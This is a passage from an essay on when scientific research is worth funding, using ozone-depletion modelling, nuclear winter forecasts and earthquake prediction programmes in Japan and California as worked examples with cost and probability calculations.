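| 1979 | About 16% | Probably a faster measured rate for HO₂ + NO, which produces OH |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Faster measured rates for reactions that remove OH, especially with nitric and peroxynitric acid |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further changes to the modelled chemistry, and lower emissions |

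Hydroxyl (OH) explains much of this change in the estimates. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, and OH releases the chlorine. OH also converts nitrogen dioxide to nitric acid, which leaves less nitric oxide to break up chlorine monoxide (ClO), the form of chlorine in the second reaction above. Because both effects increase ClO, its calculated amount in the lower stratosphere rises with the square of the amount of OH.

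The chemist Harold Johnston discusses the revised rate for HO₂ + NO in his review of ozone models. A faster rate means more OH and more ClO, and so a larger predicted ozone loss. The next revisions lowered the predicted loss. Wofsy and Logan, in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, a paper commissioned for the 1982 report, describe laboratory measurements showing that OH reacts with nitric acid faster at low temperatures than chemists had thought. With the new rates, their model had about a third as much OH at an altitude of 20 km and a little over a tenth as much ClO, roughly as expected if ClO varies with the square of OH.

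This was good science by the standards of the time. The 1979 models had overestimated ClO in the lower stratosphere by a factor of more than ten, and the new rates brought the calculations reasonably close to observations below 30 km. But Wofsy and Logan's comparison used calculations for 30° north, and nobody had measured OH below 30 km. They warned that the slow reactions responsible for the change were hard to study and might bring "further chemical surprises".

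The 1984 estimate of a 2–4% loss assumed that CFC emissions would stay at their 1980 level, and scientists understood that renewed growth would lead to larger losses. According to Reason, the Academy had even concluded by 1984 that total ozone might increase. Many governments were waiting for more research before regulating further, and the lower estimates supported that policy.

### The ozone hole

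In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% in the southern spring. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument designed in the 1920s that measures total ozone overhead by comparing sunlight at an ultraviolet wavelength that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at a nearby one that it absorbs weakly. NASA scientists confirmed the loss with satellite images that August.

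The Halley measurements had begun in the 1950s, during preparations for the International Geophysical Year, well before anyone suspected CFCs. The British government later funded them through the Natural Environment Research Council as part of its general Antarctic science. Crutzen (2004), in *Ozone Hole*, says these years of systematic measurement made a clear trend detectable.

The models had left out reactions on particles, the gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974. Modellers generally assumed that such reactions were too slow to matter. But in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, clouds form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally hold chlorine in forms that do not destroy ozone, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits this gas. The particles also hold nitric acid, which leaves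 less nitrogen dioxide in the air to bind the chlorine again.

The 40% loss is for a single region in spring, while the 2–4% estimate is a global, year-round average for decades in the future, so the loss alone does not prove the estimate wrong. But later measurements showed that ozone at middle latitudes, where most people live, had also fallen by more than the models predicted, and at different altitudes and in different seasons. The models were therefore missing something important outside Antarctica as well.

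### Negative learning

In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster proposed the term negative learning for cases in which new information moves scientific belief away from what later proves correct. Scientists can grow more confident as this happens. Ozone chemists reduced their uncertainty about gas reactions year after year, but they learned nothing from this about the reactions they had left out. The Academy's range narrowed from 5–9% to 2–4% without accounting for reactions on cloud particles.

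Oppenheimer and his colleagues also found examples in population and energy forecasting. During the American baby boom, forecasters mistook a temporary rise in births for a lasting trend. In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that science is most likely to mislead policy makers when it relies on few observations and a simplified model of a complex system.

To see how this could affect decisions, the three researchers simulated it in a standard model of the climate and the economy. They added a feedback that increases warming once the temperature has risen by 1°C, and gave the simulated decision-makers a model without it. The decision-makers observed temperatures for several decades and used Bayes' theorem to update their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. In most runs they wrongly attributed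 the extra warming to climate sensitivity and became more confident in a value that was too high. They still predicted too little future warming, and the errors in their hundred-year forecasts grew as they gathered more data.

When a hidden feedback increased warming, the decision-makers cut emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. When the feedback reduced warming, they cut emissions too much, which cost only about $10 billion. The two feedbacks were not equally strong, so the comparison is rough. The researchers measured both losses against a world in which people knew about the feedback all along. The $1.1 trillion is therefore the cost of having the wrong model, and does not show that people would have been better off without the observations.

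### When a study can do harm

The value-of-information argument depends on readers knowing how reliable a study's results are. If they do, a free study can never have negative value, because they can ignore it. But a faulty study that readers trust can be much worse than no study.

The weak study from the first section supposedly detects a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Protection again costs $10bn and prevents a loss of $1,000bn, but the danger now has a 2% chance of being real. Without the study, the government buys protection. If the study gives an all-clear, the probability falls to 0.9%, just below the break-even point, so the government doesn't buy it.

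| True detection rate | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as the government believes | $10bn | $9.1bn | $0.9bn |
| 20%, because the model lacks a process | $10bn | $17.0bn | −$7.0bn |

The study is harmful if its true detection rate is below about 55%. The government believes the rate is 60%, so a small overestimate of the study's quality can eliminate its value.

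The harm from a false all-clear depends on what the government would otherwise have done. At a probability of 0.1%, it would not have taken protective measures anyway, so a false all-clear changes nothing. In the ozone case, the falling estimates did the most harm where a government would otherwise have gone beyond banning aerosols. It is uncertain how many would have, because industry opposed regulation and several governments, including the American one, disliked it anyway.

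More studies of the same kind do not correct an error they all share, and the Academy's reports relied on models that nearly all left out the same chemistry. A funder could have asked how likely it was that the models were missing a major process, and what would happen to the ozone layer if they were. Even a rough answer would have widened the 1984 range.

The falling estimates are a reason to spend less of the ozone research budget on refining models and more on measurements that could contradict them. Before 1985 scientists had made many projections but had few data from the polar regions or the lower stratosphere. The error in the estimates is not a good reason to end ozone research, because further observation exposed it.

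### Monitoring without a forecast

Long-term monitoring is hard to defend in a budget because it has no end date, it usually finds nothing new, and its supporters often can't name the decision it will inform. The Halley record is useful evidence in the dispute over such monitoring. A funder who required a specific forecast before paying for measurements would have had no reason to send an ozone instrument to Antarctica in the 1950s.

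In the models that Wofsy and Logan describe, chlorine affected ozone mainly well above the layer where ozone is most plentiful. The Antarctic loss was largest lower down, in a season and a place that forecasters had not singled out. A research programme designed only to test these later forecasts would probably have concentrated on the wrong part of the stratosphere.

A long record also helps because ozone varies so much naturally. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, plots its seasonal changes at four stations from Peru to Leningrad on a scale from 250 to 450 Dobson units, the standard measure of the amount overhead. If the normal level is 300 units, a 3% loss is 9 units, which natural variation could easily hide in a few years of data. At Halley the loss was large enough to stand out, but scientists still needed the earlier years to know what a normal spring looked like.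 Satellites had been measuring ozone for a much shorter time.

Halley's success does not show that every long record deserves funding. People remember the station because its record led to a discovery, but plenty of instruments have run for decades without leading to one. Satellites would probably have revealed the hole before long even if the station had closed. Monitoring makes most sense when, as with Antarctic ozone, it is cheap, the quantity measured would respond to many different causes, and nobody can recover a missed year of data.

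### The research and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information, but they could not agree on limits for CFCs. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, and they later strengthened it several times.

Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the 1987 agreement. Some call it a key factor. Others give more weight to developments independent of the hole: renewed growth in CFC emissions, model projections of larger ozone losses if that growth continued, and an international assessment that had brought scientists closer to agreement. Historians have less doubt that the hole influenced the later, stricter agreements. By then researchers had linked the hole to chlorine and had also found ozone losses outside Antarctica.

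The 1974 prediction was probably the most valuable piece of research, since it identified the cause before the damage was visible. It also cost little, and the US Atomic Energy Commission supported the work although no law required research on CFCs. The next decade of modelling had more mixed results. It gave some governments a reason to wait, but it also produced the reaction rates and measuring techniques that scientists later used to explain the hole. Rowland had little patience with waiting. RealClimate's *Sherwood Rowland, CFCs, ozone depletion and the public role of scientists* (2012) quotes him asking in 1986 what use it was for a science to make predictions if people would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

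Protecting the ozone layer took more than research. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) also credits consumer boycotts, public policy and new technology, and calls the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore. Grundmann's *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) notes that several commentators have treated the Protocol's success as significant for climate policy. But CFCs were a small group of chemicals for which manufacturers could develop substitutes, so turning a scientific finding into a treaty was much easier than it is for climate change.

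If nobody had made the 1974 prediction, the British team would probably still have found the hole, because their measurements did not depend on it. But scientists would have started looking for a cause only in 1985, and no boycotts or aerosol ban would have slowed emissions before then. American production of fluorocarbons grew by 8.7% a year in the decade before 1972. If world production had kept growing at that rate, it would have tripled between 1972 and 1985. Governments would probably still have restricted CFCs, but several years later and with considerably more chlorine already in the atmosphere.

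## Nuclear winter, a forecast that can be tested only in parts

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the fighting. Scientists call this nuclear winter. Ozone chemists could eventually compare their predictions with measurements of the atmosphere, but nobody can test the whole nuclear winter forecast without a war. The forecast also has more unknowns than the asteroid forecast did, including whether a nuclear war will happen, how large it would be and how far temperatures would fall. But scientists broadly agree on the mechanism and can test many of its steps separately.

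### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the physical part of the forecast into five stages: the war, the fires, the smoke, its rise and its spread around the globe. The heat of a nuclear explosion would ignite materials over a wide area, and the blast would start more fires by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks. In a dense city with little wind, separate fires could merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and rises in one hot column. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt would give off thick smoke rich in black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs sunlight most strongly.

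Rain and snow usually remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 km up, has almost no rain, so soot that reached it could stay for years. The heat of the fires would carry some of the soot up. Sunlight would then warm the dark particles and the air around them, which would rise and carry them higher. As winds spread the soot, less sunlight would reach the ground. Land would cool within weeks, oceans more slowly, and rainfall would decline. Crops would fail where the growing season became too cold, too short or too dry.

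Each step depends on the one before. Even a huge amount of soot would have little effect on the climate if it stayed low enough for rain to wash it out.

### How much cooling scientists predicted

The Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about how a nuclear war might damage the ozone layer. He and John Birks also considered the effects of smoke. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), a report to Congress by the American defence secretary, says Crutzen and Birks used records of past forest fires to guess that a million square kilometres of forest might burn. Their 1982 paper concluded that smoke could darken large parts of the northern hemisphere for weeks, but it did not estimate the resulting cooling.

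Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a forecast of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons lowered land temperatures to about −20°C after a month and kept them below normal for 300 days. A war of only 100 megatons could cool the land by 20–40°C, according to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office. Explosive power made little difference as long as enough material burned.

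Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over a planet that was either all land or all ocean, so it left out the heat that oceans would supply to the continents. The team acknowledged that this heat would reduce the cooling. The model also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the first day, which made temperatures fall too quickly.

Later models included oceans, winds and rain:

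| Model | Predicted effect of a large war between the superpowers |
|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | Land at about −20°C after a month, and below normal for 300 days |
| Models of the early 1990s | Average cooling of 10–20°C over land |
| Rutgers group, 2007 | Global cooling of 7–8°C for years, and still 4°C after a decade |
| Rutgers group and colleagues, 2019 | Nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years |

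The last figure comes from Eos, an earth-science magazine, and the others from Scouras and colleagues and the papers they review. Land cools more than the ocean, so a global average drop of 8°C is more severe than it seems next to the earlier figures, which are for land. The later models also predict years of cold, while the 1983 team expected less than one year. Better models predicted less extreme cooling in the first months but a potentially worse long-term effect on food.

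### The National Research Council report and its cost

In 1983 the Defense Department agreed to fund a National Research Council study of nuclear winter. The council released its report in December 1984 and published it in 1985. The committee considered a 6,500-megaton war. GAO gives the resulting summer cooling as 50–77°F, but it appears to have converted a drop of 10–25°C as if it were a pair of thermometer readings. A drop of that size is 18–45°F.

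The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, unless some of the effects lay near the mild end of their ranges or scientists had overlooked a mitigating factor. It did not put confidence in any particular figure. The main unknowns it named were how much smoke there would be, how strongly it would absorb light, how high it would first rise, how much of it rain would remove early on, how the rest would move, how the disturbed atmosphere would respond, and whether the models could handle all this. Further research could narrow some of these uncertainties, but others would be hard to reduce.

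An advisory panel to the Pentagon went further. According to Weinberger, the panel thought that current knowledge ruled out neither months of freezing temperatures nor a complete absence of long-term effects.

Research to narrow this range was cheap. GAO reports that the Defense Department spent $400,000 in fiscal 1983, and that total American spending reached about $3.5m in fiscal 1985 and $5.5m in fiscal 1986. Spending in those last two years combined was less than 1% of the price of the NEO Surveyor telescope, without adjusting for inflation. NOAA's *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* (1985) set priorities for the work. Some scientists told GAO that the budget was too small to produce timely results.

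### Why the money stopped and came back

By 1994, researchers had practically stopped publishing significant papers on nuclear winter, although their work had not answered the question. Scouras and colleagues think the main reason was the end of the Cold War, which led officials to regard a large nuclear war as very unlikely. But official interest stayed low even when India, Pakistan and North Korea enlarged their arsenals and relations between the great powers worsened, so Scouras and colleagues also blame the lack of practical policy proposals, doubts about the science, and a suspicion that some researchers were really campaigning for disarmament.

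Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007 with studies of a possible war between India and Pakistan. The early work used general grants from the National Science Foundation. Later money came from a Swiss foreign-ministry task force, a Swedish physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, paid for competing studies at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. In 2020, Congress ordered a new review by the National Academies.

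Livermore calculated a substantially larger effect than Los Alamos, though both are weapons laboratories. Their findings don't fit well with what a sceptic could suspect, which is that weapons laboratories want a mild result and disarmament groups want a severe one.

### Testing one step at a time

A forecast that nobody can test whole may still depend on quantities that people can measure. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

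area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough.

Suppose researchers know each of these five quantities to within a factor of three. If every estimate is too high by that factor, the answer will be 3⁵, or 243, times too high. Independent errors partly cancel. They add as squares on a logarithmic scale, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. Determining one quantity exactly would reduce this only to a factor of 9. But if one of the five were uncertain by a factor of 30, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 57, and determining that quantity exactly would reduce it to 9. A funder should therefore look for the least certain quantity before paying to refine the others.

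In the 1980s that step was probably estimating the smoke. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for `nuclear winter' studies* (Penner, 1986) found that the published values allowed either comparatively minor effects on the climate or massive ones. A better climate model could not have shown which to expect.

In an early test of fires outside cities, the researchers Small and Bush estimated the weather, fuel, fire spread and smoke at 3,500 hypothetical targets. Their total for smoke was over 30 times lower in July than the comparable figure from Turco's team, and almost 300 times lower in January. This was strong evidence that the early papers had exaggerated the smoke from forests and grassland. The study did not test the estimates for cities, which hold far more fuel per hectare.

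Researchers can survey the fuel in cities, but many have estimated it from population density instead. Several studies also assume that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. The fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to modern cities, which have different building materials and fire-safety standards. Scientists can measure the soot from a fire directly, and Science Musings (1986) describes a forest fire in California that they used to do so, but they then have to extrapolate from a small fire to a burning city.

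Large wildfires offer a better test of whether smoke rises and persists. In 1950 a fire in Alberta sent smoke over the eastern United States and western Europe, and GAO reports that the smoke measurably lowered temperatures. In 2017 satellites tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires into the stratosphere. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites these observations as evidence that sunlight can lift soot after it leaves the fire. But forest smoke and city smoke contain different proportions of black carbon and organic matter, which affects how much sunlight they absorb and how long they stay up.

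Better data on how long soot stays in the stratosphere would matter a great deal. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills and colleagues (2014) calculated that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in previous work. At their rate, 56% of the soot would remain after five years, compared with 29–46% at the earlier rates.

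Agronomists can check crop models against harvests in unusually cold years. But most climate research on crops concerns gradual warming, and scientists can't simply reverse its results, because sudden cooling would leave farmers almost no time to adapt. A 1985 international study suggested that famine could be the main danger. One participant told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that starvation in Ethiopia and Sudan was a more representative picture of the aftermath of nuclear war than Hiroshima. How many people would starve also depends on whether governments shared or hoarded food, which crop models can't predict.

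These tests can refute the forecast more easily than they can confirm it. If almost no soot could reach the stratosphere, nuclear winter would not happen, however accurate the rest of the theory was. But even if every step passed its own test, the combination could be wrong. Thick smoke would change the winds and rain that remove it, and wildfires are too small to show this effect. The researchers could also have left out a process, as the ozone modellers did.

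### Two answers for the same war

The sharpest disagreement is about a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Mills and colleagues, at Rutgers University and two institutions in Colorado, estimated that the fires could produce about 5 million tonnes of black carbon. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a Los Alamos study of the same war using the same climate model, reported that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect". Wagman and colleagues at Livermore then tried to resolve the dispute in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020).

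| Group | How the soot gets high | Global cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers and Colorado | The modellers start with the soot in the upper part of the lower atmosphere | 1.1°C in the first year, reaching 1.6°C after five years |
| Los Alamos | A fire model calculates its rise, with less fuel and no firestorm | Modest differences in the first few years |
| Livermore | A fire model calculates its rise for different amounts of fuel | 1–1.5°C with dense urban fuel, little or none with suburban fuel |

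The Livermore temperatures come from ZME Science, a popular science site. The Livermore group also found that the climate would recover sooner than Mills and colleagues had calculated.

The Rutgers and Los Alamos groups differ mainly over how much fuel the cities contain and whether it would feed a firestorm. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two studies and likewise traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the type of fire. In 2019 Alan Robock and two colleagues from the Rutgers side objected that the fire simulated at Los Alamos was not typical of one caused by an attack on a densely populated city in India or Pakistan. The Livermore results suggest that each group could be right about a different kind of target.

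Two teams that predicted very different climates disagree about how much fuel a city contains, which surveyors could measure in Karachi or Delhi without waiting for a war. It is harder to establish whether a given amount of fuel would support a firestorm, because that also depends on wind, rubble and how the fires start.

The number of studies does not settle whether the forecast is right. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists several simulations of the same quantity of soot, 5 million tonnes. If a modeller assumes that quantity and its height, the result may be good evidence of how the climate would respond, but it is not evidence that the fires would put the soot there.

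### The 2025 review and the United Nations panel

Congress's new review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, appeared in June 2025. It ran no models of its own and gave no new estimate of the cooling. It found relatively large uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about the human response at the end of the chain. The committee also thought many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. It proposed four baseline scenarios, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one.

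Its main recommendation was a series of model comparisons, in which different teams run their models on identical inputs. The teams working on fires would first establish lower and upper limits for the amount of soot. Climate modellers would then all use the same values from that range, and crop modellers would all use the resulting climates. If two climate models gave different results, the difference would have to come from the models themselves. Critics could also see how mild the outcome would be at the lower limit, which matters because many earlier studies focused on severe cases.

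The plan has weaknesses as a guide to spending. The National Academies committee called its list of recommendations daunting and declined to rank them. Judging by its account of the uncertainty, urban fuel and fire would be a sensible place to start. The committee also named no result that would justify ending the research, so a funder who wanted a stopping rule would have to add one. For example, the funder could stop paying for climate simulations of a regional war if fire researchers agreed that even the densest plausible targets would send too little soot into the stratosphere to affect harvests.

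A separate United Nations panel of 21 scientists should report to the General Assembly in 2027. The UN's last broad study of the subject dates from 1988. The panel has seven working groups and will examine existing papers as part of its research. It held a consultation in New York in April 2026. Some governments already distrust the exercise. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, China voted in favour, and the United States and most other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*.

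The panel's deputy chair, Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, did not help its reputation for neutrality when he told Jiji Press that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". None of the cooling estimates above establishes that, and a panel that sets out to prove this claim will have trouble persuading governments that doubt the science.

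### Which decision could the research change?

In 1985 Weinberger gave Congress little reason to expect that the research would change nuclear policy. Scientists had found other global effects of nuclear war before, he wrote, and each time officials had concluded that the basic policy remained sound even if the effects were severe. The United States had to prevent nuclear war, he argued, and needed a strong deterrent to do so. If officials would choose that policy whether a nuclear winter would be severe or mild, research to find out which is of no use to them.

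History mostly supports the critics. Sagan used nuclear winter to argue for deep cuts in arsenals, to below a threshold he placed between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide. President Reagan used it to justify missile defence, and Soviet officials used it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. All of them already held these positions. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the research had much influence on either superpower's nuclear policy. They also point out that governments have an incentive not to publicise the danger, because doing so might make them look too frightened to use their own weapons, which could weaken deterrence.

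But a government can keep its deterrent and still choose different targets, smaller bombs or different heights of explosion. Weinberger himself conceded that the range of targeting options might let planners reduce the danger to the climate as they came to understand it better. If the Livermore results are right, sparing dense city centres would protect the climate far more than a modest cut in the number of warheads. Weinberger said that the United States did not target populations as such, but military and industrial targets can lie inside cities, so the results could still affect which targets planners choose.

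The research may be most useful to governments that have no nuclear weapons. They can't control whether a war happens, but they can decide how much food to store, and the food stockpile in Barrett's comparison beat asteroid tracking only when his model included nuclear war. Suppose a country could build a reserve for $2bn that would prevent a loss of $400bn if a war was followed by severe cooling. It puts the chance of a war during the reserve's lifetime at 2%. It gives even odds to two theories: on one, such a war has a 90% chance of causing severe cooling, and on the other it has none. The reserve then has an expected benefit of

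2% × 50% × 90% × $400bn = $3.6bn,

so the country builds it. A study that showed beyond doubt which theory was right would have an even chance of saving the $2bn, and would therefore be worth $1bn. That is far more than all the American spending on nuclear winter research in the mid-1980s.

The result depends on the chance of war, which researchers cannot learn by studying smoke. If that chance were below about 0.56%, the reserve would cost more than its expected benefit even if severe cooling were 90% likely after a war. The country would then not build the reserve whatever the researchers found, so the study would be worth as little to the country's food planners as Weinberger thought it was to his own planners.

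## Earthquake prediction programmes in Japan and California

Nobody can test the whole nuclear winter forecast without a war, but earthquakes happen often enough to test predictions of them. According to *Trends and Problems in Earthquake Prediction Research* (Matsumura, 2009), Japan and the surrounding area have about one magnitude 7 earthquake a year and one magnitude 8 earthquake a decade. The Japanese government has funded prediction research since 1965, and in the 1980s American scientists built a smaller programme around a forecast for one stretch of fault in California. Neither programme gave a usable warning. The Californian forecast had a deadline, so everyone could see when it failed. The Japanese government built a system on a forecast with no deadline, and that system lasted about four decades.

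A short-term earthquake prediction is a claim that an earthquake is coming within hours or days, based on precursors, which are changes in the ground shortly before the fault breaks. A long-term forecast is the probability of an earthquake over a period such as thirty years, which seismologists calculate mainly from the dates of past earthquakes.

### The Tokai warning and the 1978 law

In 1962 leading Japanese seismologists drew up a plan for prediction research, known as the Blueprint, and the government began to fund it three years later. In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, warned of a great earthquake under Suruga Bay, in the Tokai region southwest of Tokyo, where strain had been building up since the last one in 1854. *How Should Disaster Base Hospitals Prepare for Dialysis Therapy after Earthquakes?*, a paper from a hospital in the region, quotes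 him as saying that it would not be surprising if the earthquake came tomorrow. His forecast gave a place, a mechanism and a rough size, but it set no time limit, so it could not be proved wrong by years without an earthquake.

In 1978 Japan passed a law to prepare for this earthquake. The law marked out the area where the shaking would be worst and made the Japan Meteorological Agency responsible for monitoring that area. The agency set up a committee of experts, who met every month and would have to judge whether the earthquake was imminent. This could work only if the fault gave some sign beforehand and the experts recognised it in time.

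Earthquake prediction seemed plausible in 1978. Chinese officials had issued a warning before the Haicheng earthquake of 1975, and many people had taken shelter. A Japanese group had noticed that the area around Oaxaca in Mexico was unusually quiet and published a warning, and an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 struck there the following year. Anomalies in small tremors, ground movement, groundwater and radon preceded a magnitude 7 earthquake near Japan's Izu Peninsula in 1978. But the Tangshan earthquake of 1976 killed 240,000 people in China without warning. A few successes are weak evidence unless someone also counts the earthquakes that had no precursors and the apparent precursors that no earthquake followed.

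The prediction money paid for a national network to record small tremors and for research centres at universities and national institutes. Local governments in Shizuoka, the prefecture most at risk, also rebuilt hospitals, schools and welfare facilities. By 2015, 95.5% of Shizuoka's designated disaster hospitals had earthquake-resistant buildings, compared with 85.2% nationally. These buildings will protect people even if nobody predicts the earthquake. They are a benefit of Ishibashi's warning, which cost very little, and they did not depend on the search for precursors.

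### The earthquakes that came instead

In January 1995 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 killed more than 6,400 people in and around Kobe, well to the west of the Tokai region. Seismologists had included Kobe in an area they wanted to monitor more closely, and some reports had forecast an earthquake there, but residents had hardly considered the danger and nobody issued a warning. The government then stopped relying on short-term prediction for most of the country and turned to long-term forecasts. It also removed "prediction" from the name of its research headquarters.

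The Tokai committee survived this review because, according to Matsumura, the 1978 law still required it and officials still hoped to predict that one earthquake.

The headquarters published a complete national hazard map in 2005. Matsumura compared the published probabilities with ten strong earthquakes since 2003. The forecasters had given two of them, both on undersea plate boundaries, 30-year probabilities of 60% and 98%. The other eight had averaged 0.226%. Matsumura divided Japan into 1,850 zones, each about the size of the area that breaks in a magnitude 7 earthquake. If every zone had a probability of 0.226% over 30 years, Japan should have had about 0.7 such earthquakes in five years, and the chance of eight or more was about one in a million. He calls this a simple trial calculation, but a discrepancy that large is hard to attribute to chance. One cause was that the map left out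 many faults. It included 178 smaller active faults, and Matsumura estimated that Japan had more than 500.

In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan's northeast coast. The tsunami killed thousands of people and wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. National Geographic's *Will we ever… predict earthquakes?* reports that Japanese scientists had not thought such a large earthquake possible there, and that the hazard maps pointed to three zones farther south, including Tokai.

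The Japanese government did not accept until 2017 that nobody could predict the Tokai earthquake with the certainty the 1978 law required. It did not repeal the law, but the Meteorological Agency stopped preparing to announce such a prediction. The agency began instead to issue notices when unusual activity raises the chance of a great earthquake anywhere along the southern coast.

### The Parkfield forecast

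Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a thinly populated part of central California on the San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) proposed that the same patch of fault broke each time. In their model, the moving plates load the patch at a constant rate until the stress reaches a fixed limit and the patch breaks. A smaller shock can set off the earthquake early, but nothing can delay it.

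Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as early and left it out of their calculation. A straight line through the other five dates gave an expected date of January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years, so they expected the next earthquake before 1993. Most of this precision came from leaving out 1934. The same method applied to all six dates gives an expected date of 1983 and an interval of about plus or minus 17 years.

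In a note at the end of the paper, they called the significance of the 95% figure "extremely limited" because they had so few earthquakes to work with. The note also gives a probability of 67% from another method, and 31% if earthquakes at Parkfield came at random at the same average rate. But federal and state review panels approved the forecast with the 95% figure attached. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), it was the first earthquake prediction either panel had approved.

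The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the state of California each put in $1m to start equipping the area. The scientists wanted to record the earthquake in detail and, if possible, to predict it a few days ahead. They set up a scale of alerts, and in October 1992 a shock of about magnitude 4.7 triggered the highest level, meaning a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. State officials alerted local governments in under an hour, but the earthquake did not come, either then or after a second top-level alert in November 1993. If 37% was right and the two alerts were independent, there was a 40% chance that both would be false alarms, so they are weak evidence of whether the scale was accurate.

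As the deadline approached, the federal panel that had approved the forecast appointed a working group to review it. The group's report, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, found that the model was too simple, because it required the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes to be alike and they had moved the ground by measurably different amounts. The reviewers thought Bakun and Lindh should have estimated the probability that their assumptions were correct, which would have widened the forecast window. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction for any calculated risk. Newer estimates put the chance of the earthquake at about 10% a year.

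The reviewers recommended continuing the experiment, largely because it was cheap. Closing it would have saved only about $600,000 a year, because most of its annual budget of about $1.8m paid the salaries of scientists whom USGS would have employed anyway. With a 10% chance of the earthquake each year, the average wait would be ten years, so the expected cost of recording it was about $6m.

### What the 2004 earthquake taught

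The earthquake occurred on 28 September 2004, almost twelve years after the deadline. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected section of fault. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, call it the best recorded earthquake in the world up to then.

The instruments recorded no statistically significant precursor. Earthquakes of about magnitude 5 had come shortly before the main shocks of 1934 and 1966, but nothing similar happened in 2004. The strain data suggest that the rupture began in a patch probably less than 30 metres across, which would help explain why the sensors detected no precursor. An earthquake of this size can therefore start without a precursor that a dense network can detect. Larger earthquakes might behave differently, but anyone who proposes to predict them now has to explain why they would.

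The recordings also counted against the time-predictable model, a popular theory of when earthquakes happen. In this model, the further a fault slips in one earthquake, the longer it takes to rebuild the strain that causes the next. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake should then have happened much earlier. An earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 may have delayed it, but by a few years at most.

Engineers learned how much the shaking could vary close to the fault. One instrument recorded an acceleration more than twice that of gravity, among the highest ever measured. Seismologists could use these measurements to improve estimates of how strongly the ground will shake, which matter for designing buildings whether or not anyone knows the date of the next earthquake. Bakun, one of the two scientists who made the original forecast, also co-wrote *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment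 from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005), which concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still out of reach and recommended concentrating on models of ground shaking.

### Why the failed forecast was informative

The Parkfield forecast could be proved wrong because it specified an event and a deadline. Suppose that in 1985 a funder considered two views equally likely, one giving the earthquake a 95% chance of occurring by 1993 and the other a 31% chance. The probability of no earthquake by then was 5% under the first view and 69% under the second. If the deadline passed without the earthquake, the funder would use Bayes' theorem to lower the probability of the first view from 50% to about 7%.

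Ishibashi's warning gave no probability for any period, so no such calculation is possible for it. Seismologists learned a good deal about the region from the monitoring, but they could not tell from the earthquake's absence whether the warning had been sound.

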